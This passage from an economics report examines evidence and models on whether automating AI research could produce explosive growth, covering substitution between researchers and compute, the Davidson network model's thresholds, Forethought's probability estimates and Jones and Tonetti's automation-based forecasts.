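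The second estimate depends only on headcount, because E is fixed at a third of T. It measures whether companies employed fewer people, for a given amount of training, when pay was high relative to the price of computing power. But a company that has just raised a lot of money may increase pay and hire quickly at the same time. That would push the estimate towards or below zero, even if labour could easily replace experiments.

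The theory requires the coefficient on ln T to equal 1 − σ, so this coefficient would provide a check on the second version. Whitfill and Wu leave it free and report only the coefficient on prices. If the two coefficients imply different values of σ, either the second version or its data are wrong.

### How well the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

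| Sample or method | Observations | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

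They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the last column, but the baseline estimate is less stable. A different calculation of computing prices moves it across 1, from 2.58 to 0.89. A change this large is unsurprising, because a steeper fall in prices makes the same growth in computing power look like a weaker response. In the invented history, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing power instead of a tenfold one would halve the first column's σ from 2 to 1. For the period since 2020, which is the most relevant to a forecast, the baseline estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

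**Common trends** are probably the most serious problem. Over the decade, chips became cheaper, training runs grew and companies used more computing power per employee. Any two series that rise steadily will appear closely related, and separate constants for each company don't remove a trend they all share. Suppose the true σ is 1, but the discovery that larger models work better made computing power ten times as valuable relative to labour while its relative price fell to a tenth. Computing power per employee would then rise 100-fold, and the regression would estimate σ as 2.

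**Prices may also respond to research.** If better tools make researchers more productive, companies may pay them more and give each of them more computing power. To reduce this bias, Whitfill and Wu use local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, arguing that these wages affect an AI company's choice of inputs only through what it must pay. The estimates barely change. But local wages are a weak predictor in the second version, with an F-statistic of 9.9, and economists usually want at least 10. An instrument also can't show which definition of the input is right.

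**The imputed research computing power** could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu use a ratio of experiments to training of 1 to 3, rather than 9 to 1, though the two figures may define training differently. The constant absorbs an error in the ratio that is the same factor every year, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias both estimates. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, since they in effect assume that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

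The data cover only four companies, and DeepMind and OpenAI account for most of the observations. Whitfill and Wu's standard errors allow for correlated errors within each company, but such standard errors tend to be too small with so few companies. They also simulated errors in the data, which raised the standard errors to 0.66 for the baseline and 0.42 for the second version. Even with these larger standard errors, the 95% intervals of the main estimates lie on opposite sides of 1. More company-years of the same kind would therefore narrow both intervals but wouldn't show which estimate to believe.

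The companies in the panel moved towards more computing power per researcher, while automation would give them far more researchers per chip. Even with a perfect estimate of σ from this history, a forecast would depend on that estimate holding at ratios of researchers to chips that no company has yet experienced.

### Randomised trials and surveys

Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings "inconclusive". Data quality aside, it says no one knows whether the need for experimental computing power rises with the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways to find out more.

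The most direct method is to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Random assignment removes both the common trends and the effect of research on prices, but they note it would be expensive. Suppose σ is about 0.55, λ is 1, and teams with identical resources typically differ in progress by a factor of 1.65. By a rough calculation, a trial that doubles each input separately and then both together would need about 3,500 teams for an 80% chance of detecting that σ is below 1. If the trial raised the inputs tenfold instead, about 40 teams would be enough, because bottlenecks are much easier to detect when one input is plentiful.

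The second suggestion is to use AI labour in place of human labour. Few laboratories could give a team ten times as many human researchers, but ten times as many AI agents would be easier to provide. The result would also apply more directly to automated research. To distinguish between the two versions of the model, a laboratory would have to repeat the trial with target models of different sizes and see whether the useful amount of computing power per researcher rises with model size.

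The third and cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. In the CES model, the two inputs are substitutes if the product of the first two gains is greater than the third, and complements if it is smaller. Answers of 1.3, 1.4 and 2 give a product of 1.82 and a σ of about 0.55, while answers of 1.4, 1.5 and 2 give a product of 2.1 and a σ of about 1.7. Few managers could judge such gains to within a tenth, so a survey would need to collect many answers or ask about much larger changes.

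### What researchers have tried so far

No one appears to have published a trial that varies both inputs at random. The closest is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' skill at designing experiments, built from eight new research tasks. An AI system proposes experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the AI system interprets the results. The coding agent is the same in every run. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, but the system can do any amount of thinking within a 120-hour limit.

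Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing power human and AI researchers need to reach the same score. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgement can therefore replace experiments on these tasks. Sceptics of a software explosion doubt this kind of substitution.

They also varied how much a single system, Claude Opus 5.0, thought. In the most demanding setting, it had to keep generating text between experiments instead of waiting for results. It wrote down numerical predictions, set conditions for stopping an experiment early and searched more of the literature. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with computing power as it was at its normal maximum effort, and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.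 The central estimate equals about 1.4 months of recent improvement in AI systems on the benchmark, which suggests that improving a researcher's ability may save more experiments than making it work harder.

Jaffe and Sherburn don't estimate σ, and a single comparison couldn't provide it. The comparison shows how much computing power a given amount of extra thinking replaces, while σ describes how quickly that amount shrinks as thinking replaces more and more of the experiments. Estimating σ would require several levels of thinking, each tested with several computing budgets, and narrower margins of error.

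The tasks also favour substitution because each fits on one chip and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both systems they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Experiments this small can't show whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

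METR's agents in the NanoGPT contest also combined AI labour with real experiments. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but this doesn't show that computing power was the scarce input, because the agents had continuous access to four groups of H100 chips and probably used them wastefully, as METR acknowledges. METR didn't vary thinking and computing power separately, so its results can't show how far one could have replaced the other.

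The closest work to the proposed survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers. Most said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on faster progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so abundant AI labour would not produce an enormous speed-up. The interviewers asked how much faster 3, 10 and 30 years of progress might happen, but didn't ask for the three comparisons needed to calculate σ. The answers suggest that labour and computing power are complements, but they describe work organised around human researchers, and researchers with far more AI labour might choose different experiments.

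## Several research sectors that feed one another

A shortage of computing power limits AI research only while the stock of chips is fixed. AI could help to design better chips, and if it made the economy richer, companies could afford more of them. Davidson and colleagues combine these links in one model, in which better AI speeds up research on software, chips and other technologies and raises the economic output that funds more AI. Growth in their model can become explosive even when growth from software research alone would fade. With their central figures, this requires AI to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector.

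### Two linked technologies

Consider AI software and computer chips, each with a fixed number of human researchers. Progress in each field gets harder as that field advances and easier as the other one does:

g₁ ∝ A₁^(−β₁) · A₂^(φ₁₂)

g₂ ∝ A₂^(−β₂) · A₁^(φ₂₁)

The new exponent, φ₁₂, measures the spillover from the second field to the first. When the second field's technology improves by 1%, progress in the first field speeds up by φ₁₂ percent.

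Suppose both β's are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6. If chips did not improve, each doubling of software efficiency would cut software's growth rate by 29%. The same would be true of chips if software did not improve. But when both technologies double, the spillovers more than make up for the diminishing returns, and both growth rates rise by 7%. With spillovers of 0.4, both would fall by 7%.

When the spillovers differ, growth explodes if

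(φ₁₂ / β₁) · (φ₂₁ / β₂) > 1

The first factor is the long-run percentage gain in software from a permanent 1% gain in chips, and the second is the gain in chips from a 1% gain in software. Their product gives the size of a 1% gain after it has gone once around the loop, which is 1.44% in the example.

A strong link in one direction can't make up for a missing link in the other. If φ₁₂ is 2 but φ₂₁ is only 0.1, a 1% gain comes back as 0.8% and growth slows. Most past technologies may have been in roughly this position. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that the difference with AI may be how much of the research it would do.

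Explosive growth can also be slow. If the first doubling in the symmetric example takes two years, the solution reaches infinity only after about 30 years.

### Output that pays for more chips

Companies already reinvest part of their output in machines and buildings, which produce more output. This loop doesn't explode because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. The loop would be stronger if companies could also buy workers.

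Human history offers a partial precedent. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, note that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm, which supported still more people. The loop weakened once greater wealth stopped leading to larger families.

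Chips that run AI workers could restore it. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in producing goods and services, and output rises by 10%. Companies buy 10% more chips, which raises output by another 2%, which pays for chips that raise it by 0.4%, and so on. The rounds shrink toward zero, and the total gain is 12.5%, a quarter more than the original. If AI did all the production tasks, each round would be as large as the last, and the economy could keep growing at a constant rate without better technology.

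### The full condition

Davidson and colleagues combine the research loops and the economic loop in one condition. Growth is explosive if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Automation share in the production of goods and services | Varies |
| fS | Automation share in AI software research | Varies |
| fH | Automation share in computer hardware research | Varies |
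| fA | Automation share in research on all other technology | Varies |
| rS | Returns to research in AI software | About 1 |
| rH | Returns to research in computer hardware | 5 |
| rA | Returns to research in economy-wide productivity | 0.32 |
| 1−α | Labour's share of national income (α is capital's share) | 0.6 |

The values of rH and rA come from Bloom and colleagues' study of chips and American productivity, and the value of rS, about 1, is close to the estimates for measured software.

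The condition adds four terms because every loop passes through the same pool of AI labour. The size of that pool is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and spending on chips, so its percentage growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of all three.

If AI labour rises by 1% and stays there, software research gains fS% more input, so software eventually improves by fS·rS%. Chips likewise improve by fH·rH%. Output rises by fY% because AI does some of the production work. Research on other technology raises productivity by fA·rA%, and output rises by more than that because a richer economy also builds more ordinary capital. With a labour share of 0.6, each 1% gain in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7% (1/0.6).

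Adding these gains gives the second round of growth in AI labour. If the sum is 0.5, the rounds shrink from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, and AI labour ends up 2% higher. If the sum exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last.

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to rS > 1, the threshold of the single-sector model. In both models, λ affects how fast growth accelerates but not whether it does.

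### Where automation counts most

With the central values, the four coefficients are 1 for production, 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, for other research, which add up to 7.53. Growth becomes explosive when the automation share reaches 1 divided by the sum of the coefficients for the sectors that AI enters.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
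| All four sectors equally | 1 / 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 / (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 / 1 | About 100% |
| Production only | 1 / 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 1 / 0.53 | Impossible |

The low thresholds come almost entirely from hardware. Automating a fifth of chip research would be enough by itself to cross the threshold, but automating all research outside software and chips would not. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. The coefficients above give a factor of five.

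Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate. If the human workforce grows at a constant rate, the equations above give a doubling at about 7%, and growth of 1.5 times the old rate at 5% automation, 3.7 times at 10% and about nine times at 12%. A small error in the automation share therefore has little effect on predicted growth when automation is low, but a large effect near the threshold.

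The next table shows the effect of changing one of the returns. The last column gives the condition's sum when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors.

| Assumption | Share needed in all sectors | Share needed in hardware research only | Sum with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 13% | 20% | 1.33 |
| rH = 3 | 18% | 33% | 1.23 |
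| rH = 2.5 | 20% | 40% | 1.20 |
| rS = 0.8 | 14% | 20% | 1.13 |
| rS = 0.32 | 15% | 20% | 0.65 |

Halving rH raises the uniform threshold from 13% to about 20%, while cutting rS by two thirds barely changes it. For the case in the last column, rS matters far more. The 13% figure and a forecast that starts from automated software research therefore depend on different evidence.

A lower rH is worth testing, mainly because the estimates of about 5 give the return to expanding whole research budgets, not AI labour alone. Bloom and colleagues' value of 5 measures progress by the number of transistors on a chip. The condition needs the computing power that a dollar buys, for which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also report an r of about 5. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces the return to AI labour from 5 to 3, the value used in the second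 row of the table.

The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's result for OpenAI. They found that accounting for the computing power used in experiments cuts the returns to software research about threefold, to roughly 0.32. They applied that correction to a fixed stock of chips, but chips in the network model keep improving. The correction is therefore too large if the extra chips also go to experiments, but about right if companies use them mainly to run more AI workers.

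A forecaster also has to know the automation shares. Davidson and colleagues describe these as observable, along with the labour share and the returns to research. But Cunningham and colleagues count direct measures of how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces, among the biggest unknowns. AI companies and chip makers could both publish such figures, and the chip makers' would be more useful for the 13% threshold.

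### Software that would fade on its own

The difference from a single-sector model is clearest when rS is a little below 1. Suppose rS is 0.8, λ is 1, and AI takes over all software research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 19% longer than the one before, and a forecaster using the single-sector model concludes that progress will keep slowing.

Now let AI also do 5% of the tasks in each of the other sectors. The sum becomes

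0.05 + 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 1.13

and growth explodes. This may seem like a lot to get from 5%. The reason is that automated software research multiplies any improvement in chips. If computing power rises by 1%, there is 1% more AI labour, which improves software by 0.8%, which creates more AI labour, and so on. These rounds add up to a gain of 4% in software. Together with the 1% gain in computing power, they give 5% more AI labour.

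AI workers in the other sectors turn each 1% gain in AI labour into 0.33% more computing power. A 5% gain in AI labour therefore produces about 1.6% more computing power, more than the 1% that started the round. With an rS of 0.32, the multiplier is only about 1.5 and the round produces only 0.48% more computing power, so growth fades.

Hardware research supplies 0.25 of the 0.33. If AI did 5% of the tasks in production and other research but none in hardware research, the sum would be 0.88. If AI did 5% of the tasks in hardware research and none in any other sector except software, the sum would be 1.05. Most of the effect of assuming "5% elsewhere" therefore comes from one small industry rather than from a modest spread of AI across the economy.

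The single-sector model can still be the better guide to the first year or two. Chip makers need time to turn a new design into a working product, so a forecaster can reasonably hold the chips fixed over that period. That assumption would be hard to defend over a decade. Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

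### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate their model, using recent trends in AI progress to set the starting speeds. In the simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the solution goes to infinity (a singularity) within six years.

The simulation begins on a balanced growth path, but recent AI progress may not have been balanced. Over a decade, Stockfish improved much faster than its fitted long-run rate. If AI software has also been improving faster than its long-run rate, a simulation that starts at today's speed starts too fast. The simulation also uses investment rates that its authors call unrealistic.

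When rS is 1, the speed-up depends heavily on investment in computing power. If AI does all the software research and λ is 1, the growth rate of software is proportional to the stock of computing power. If that stock doubles every seven months, software progress becomes ten times as fast in about two years. If spending on chips stays flat and chips improve at the rate of Moore's law, doubling every two years, the same speed-up takes about 6.6 years. If the stock stays constant, so does the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electrical power or capital may constrain the growth of computing power.

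The model also assumes that automation arrives as a sudden shock, which makes the singularity come sooner than if companies introduced it over months or years, as they probably would. It holds research shares fixed as well, so workers and chips don't move to the sector where they would do the most good. This probably makes the singularity come later, because there would otherwise be a strong reason to shift effort into hardware research.

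Explosive growth need not be fast. Davidson and colleagues say that close to the threshold, output may take many decades to reach infinity. A rough calculation shows why. It treats the whole network as one technology whose r equals the sum in the condition, and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Sum in the condition | Years to infinity, λ = 1 | Years to infinity, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
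| 1.33 | 6 | 15 |
| 1.13 | 13 | 32 |
| 1.05 | 31 | 76 |

The six years in the first row match the simulation only by coincidence, because this calculation ignores differences in speed between sectors. It is more informative to compare the rows. Lowering rS from 1 to 0.8 leaves growth explosive but doubles the time it takes, and a λ similar to Stockfish's more than doubles it again. Forecasting a time such as six years therefore requires good values for λ in every important sector, although the condition for explosive growth can be checked without them.

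### When some tasks stay human

The thresholds and the simulation assume that abundant AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case, in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector, a 1% increase in AI labour raises the sector's total input by 0.13%, however much AI labour there already is. A millionfold increase in AI labour raises total input sixfold, and total input can keep growing without limit as AI labour grows.

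If σ is below 1, extra AI labour raises total input by less and less. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI. The condition still applies, but the elasticity of each sector's input with respect to AI labour replaces that sector's automation share, and this elasticity falls over time.

AI can offset the fall by taking over new tasks. With AI labour spread evenly over the tasks it does, and human labour over the rest, the CES formula gives a simple rule. The elasticity stays constant if

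f / (1−f) rises in proportion to (AI labour / human labour)^(1−σ)

The left side is the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. For every 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour, this ratio has to rise by about 0.5% if σ is 0.5, but by only 0.2% if σ is 0.8.

For example, suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research and no others. With an rH of 5, this puts the economy exactly at the threshold. At first, each task gets the same amount of labour whether AI or people do it, so the elasticity is also 20%.

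| Growth in AI labour relative to human labour | Elasticity if AI takes over no new tasks, σ = 0.8 | Elasticity if AI takes over no new tasks, σ = 0.5 | Automation share needed to keep the elasticity at 20%, σ = 0.8 | Automation share needed to keep the elasticity at 20%, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12% | 2.4% | 28% | 44% |
| 100-fold | 7.3% | 0.25% | 39% | 71% |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3% | 0.02% | 50% | 89% |

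With σ at 0.5 and no new automation, a tenfold rise in AI labour reduces the sum in the condition from 1 to 0.12. The loop is then so weak that hardware progress again depends almost entirely on people. To prevent this, AI would have to more than double its share of tasks while its labour grew tenfold.

A steady pace of automation isn't enough for an explosion either. Suppose the share of tasks that only people can do halves every year and σ is 0.5. AI labour can then grow at most about fourfold a year in the long run, because any faster growth tightens the bottleneck from human tasks until growth slows to that rate. That would transform the economy, but it is still exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating, automation must accelerate too, and the last human tasks must disappear within a finite time.

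Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This is correct, but their forecast then depends on the speed of automation, which their model takes as given. Tadepalli's condition for capability goes further by letting the share of tasks that only humans can do fall as technology improves. Neither the 13% threshold nor the six-year simulation includes bottlenecks, so both describe what would happen if bottlenecks had little effect.

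### Links that are weak or slow

The network model assumes that a gain in software efficiency increases AI labour by the same proportion in every kind of work, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of both AI chip designers and AI office workers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. They argue that broad capabilities may be less sensitive to algorithmic efficiency, so AI could rapidly improve itself without affecting the rest of the economy as quickly.

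In the earlier example with an rS of 0.8, suppose a 1% gain in software adds only 0.5% to AI labour outside software research. A 1% rise in computing power still leads to a 4% gain in software, but AI labour in the other sectors now rises by 3% instead of 5%. Multiplying that 3% by 0.33 gives a further rise in computing power of just under 1%, so the explosion no longer occurs, even though no automation share or value of r has changed. Nobody has measured how much software gains add to AI labour in other sectors, but a company could do so by comparing how much each new model speeds up AI research and chip design.

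Ord objects that models of this kind ignore how long each cycle of a feedback loop takes. His estimates for AI range from seconds, for a system that rewrites the software tools around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips. This is a problem for the network model because the sector with the largest coefficient has the slowest loop, and a loop that takes decades can't contribute to a singularity in six years.

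Some hardware research also takes less time. Engineers can improve chip designs for existing factories without waiting for a new manufacturing process, and AI could help with that soon. But Bloom and colleagues' r of 5 covers a period when the industry kept getting new manufacturing processes. Without them, design improvements would probably run out sooner, so a six-year forecast should use a lower rH than a thirty-year one.

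Trammell's ceiling on parallel research applies to each sector separately, but progress in one sector may raise the ceiling in another. Faster chips shorten experiments whose steps must run in sequence, so hardware progress could raise the ceiling in software research. A ceiling in hardware research would be harder to raise, since testing a new factory process involves physical work that no software can skip.

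Ord also argues that the model may be too cautious. Davidson and colleagues let AI become more efficient but not more intelligent, so he regards what they describe as an explosion of labour. He treats it as roughly a lower bound, because a company that can improve both efficiency and intelligence should do at least as well as one that can improve only efficiency. He adds that there is still no model of an intelligence explosion in the proper sense.

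Davidson and colleagues present their result as a possibility. Besides bottlenecks and the pace of automation, they mention physical limits on building computing power. Such limits would weaken the economic loop first, because money creates more AI labour only if it can buy more chips.

### Forethought's judged probabilities

In March 2025, before the network model appeared as a working paper, Forethought published a rough research note on the same question for a world in which AI already does all the work of improving AI. In it, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate three loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They estimate the probability that each loop alone would make progress accelerate, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

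| Loop | Judged r | Probability that it accelerates alone | Probability together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The software estimate starts from measured efficiency gains and is adjusted for growing capabilities and limited computing power, which gives a central r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate for chip technology starts from the value of 3 for AI labour described above. This is doubled to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. It is then lowered to about 4 because further progress will be harder, and lowered again by an unstated amount because experts expect current chip technology to approach its physical limits.

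The argument for chip production is different because making chips involves building things as well as inventing them. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1. If they also improve robot technology, r is higher. Scarce raw materials would push r down, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. This is the economic loop of the network model with full automation, where fY is 1 and any gain from research takes the sum above the threshold.

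The note combines the loops by adding their r values, as the condition does when every automation share is 1. Even without this addition, two independent loops with probabilities of 50% and 65% would give an 82.5% chance that at least one accelerates alone, and all three would give 96.5%. The published figures, 75% and 90%, are lower because the loops can fail together. All three are weak if greater intelligence helps little with research, and both chip loops are weak if extra computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent.

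The same correlation affects the network model. Errors in its three returns are linked, even though rH and rA come from one study and rS from another, because all three describe human researchers. If AI labour is a poor substitute for them, every term in the sum falls together. Halving all three returns raises the uniform threshold from 13% to 23% and lowers the sum for full software automation with 5% automation elsewhere from 1.33 to 0.69.

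## Past automation and bottlenecks across the economy

The network model takes the pace of automation as given, while two models of the whole economy try to derive it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) extrapolate from the tasks that machines have taken over in the United States since 1950. In their main scenario, yearly growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, derives automation from the growth of computing power. In its default scenario, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year by 2027. Both models include bottlenecks, so bottlenecks alone can't explain the gap between their forecasts.

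### Tasks as weak links

Jones and Tonetti model production as a long list of tasks combined with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. People or machines can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links because total output depends on the scarcest of them.

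When machines take over some tasks, the remaining ones become more valuable. Jones (2026), in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides read scans. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

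Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they estimate accounts for half of all pay, or a third of the economy.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
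|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (33%) | +19% | +50% | 3.4-fold |
| Everything except 5% of costs | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, which describes substitution between tasks when the division of work stays fixed. They base this value mainly on other studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital, citing a review with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. The measured values should exceed σ because companies in those studies could respond to prices by automating more tasks.

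They also cite the fall in information technology's share of American business income, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far cheaper and more abundant. A σ below 1 predicts such a fall. But we can't determine from this fall or the earlier studies whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

### Estimating the past pace of automation

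No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that already existed in 1950, and to estimate how automated each one was in each decade. The estimated average automation share for American private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

The automation rate, x, is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The human share fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, so

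x = ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 ≈ 1.7% a year

At this rate, the number of human tasks halves every 40 years.

The next step is to work out how much growth this explains. When machines take over a task, the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker. In the model,

growth of labour-augmenting productivity = improvement of people + other sources + x / (1−σ)

Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, the last term is 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4%. That leaves roughly −0.1% for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do their tasks. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and 35% of income went to machines, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

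This calculation assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. If the assumption holds, the figures for machines' lead in the next table are lower bounds.

Companies switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the productivity gain comes only later, as the machines keep improving. To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti ask how much lower productivity growth would have been if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, or after 1987 in the sectors with shorter records.

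| Sector | Automation rate | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Productivity growth | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | 1.8% | 50% |

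The 87% figure is less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which used a σ of 0.5, put the loss at 134%, more than all the growth that occurred. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The January draft called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in the results, and the March version still warns that the numbers may change.

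### What the history identifies

In the growth equation, the automation rate x and σ appear only together, as x / (1−σ). An automation rate of 1.7% with a σ of 0.3 fits the data as well as 1.2% with a σ of 0.5, or 2.2% with a σ of 0.1. In the January draft, halving the automation rate had the same effect on every result as lowering σ from 0.5 to zero. More years of productivity data won't separate x from σ, which is the same kind of problem as separating λ from β.

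The data don't determine the combined term either, because no one has measured how much people improved at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose a value of 0.5% a year for the future by introspection. With a σ of 0.3, "other sources" must then have reduced productivity by 0.6% a year. They suggest that capital and labour may increasingly have gone to less productive uses, but they have no direct evidence.

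### Simulated growth to 2060 and beyond

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Companies spend part of their output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set the returns to research, r, to 1/3, rounded from Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate.

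The strength of this loop is

Φ = r · (θ_L + θ_K · s / (1−s))

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in the productivity of people and machines from 1% more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Φ plays the same role as the sum in the network condition: growth explodes if it exceeds 1. For private business, θ_L is 0.5, θ_K is 4.13 and s is 0.36, which gives

Φ = 1/3 · (0.5 + 4.13 · 0.57) ≈ 0.95

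Jones and Tonetti also simulate a break with the past, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer sector.

| | Past pattern continues | Computer-sector pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
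| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Infinite income in the equations | Only if machines eventually do every task, and not this century | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones's slides from May 2026 contain a newer version of the fast scenario, with growth of 13% in 2040. His slow scenario hardly changed.

Each scenario has three possible endings. Machines may eventually do every task, 3% of tasks may always need people, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. Past data can't show which will happen, and if the past pattern continues, all three look almost the same for 75 years. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve.

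Whether growth explodes depends on inputs that we can't determine precisely from historical data. This is easy to test with Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, which is the sum of the improvement of people (0.5%) and x / (1−σ), divided by the growth of total output (3%).

| σ | Φ if x = 0.85% | Φ if x = 1.7% | Φ if x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
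| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

ChatGPT estimated that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, and an error of a few percentage points is enough to move Φ across the threshold. If the true share was 75%, x is 1.35% and Φ is 0.81. If it was 87%, x is 2.2% and Φ is 1.2.

Projections for the next few decades depend much less on σ. Growth exploded in the central case of the January draft, which had a σ of 0.5 and a Φ of 1.40, but income in 2060 was only 19% above trend, compared with 13% in the March version. A one-time 25% rise in research productivity mattered more, increasing the January draft's income gain in 2040 from 4% to 22%.

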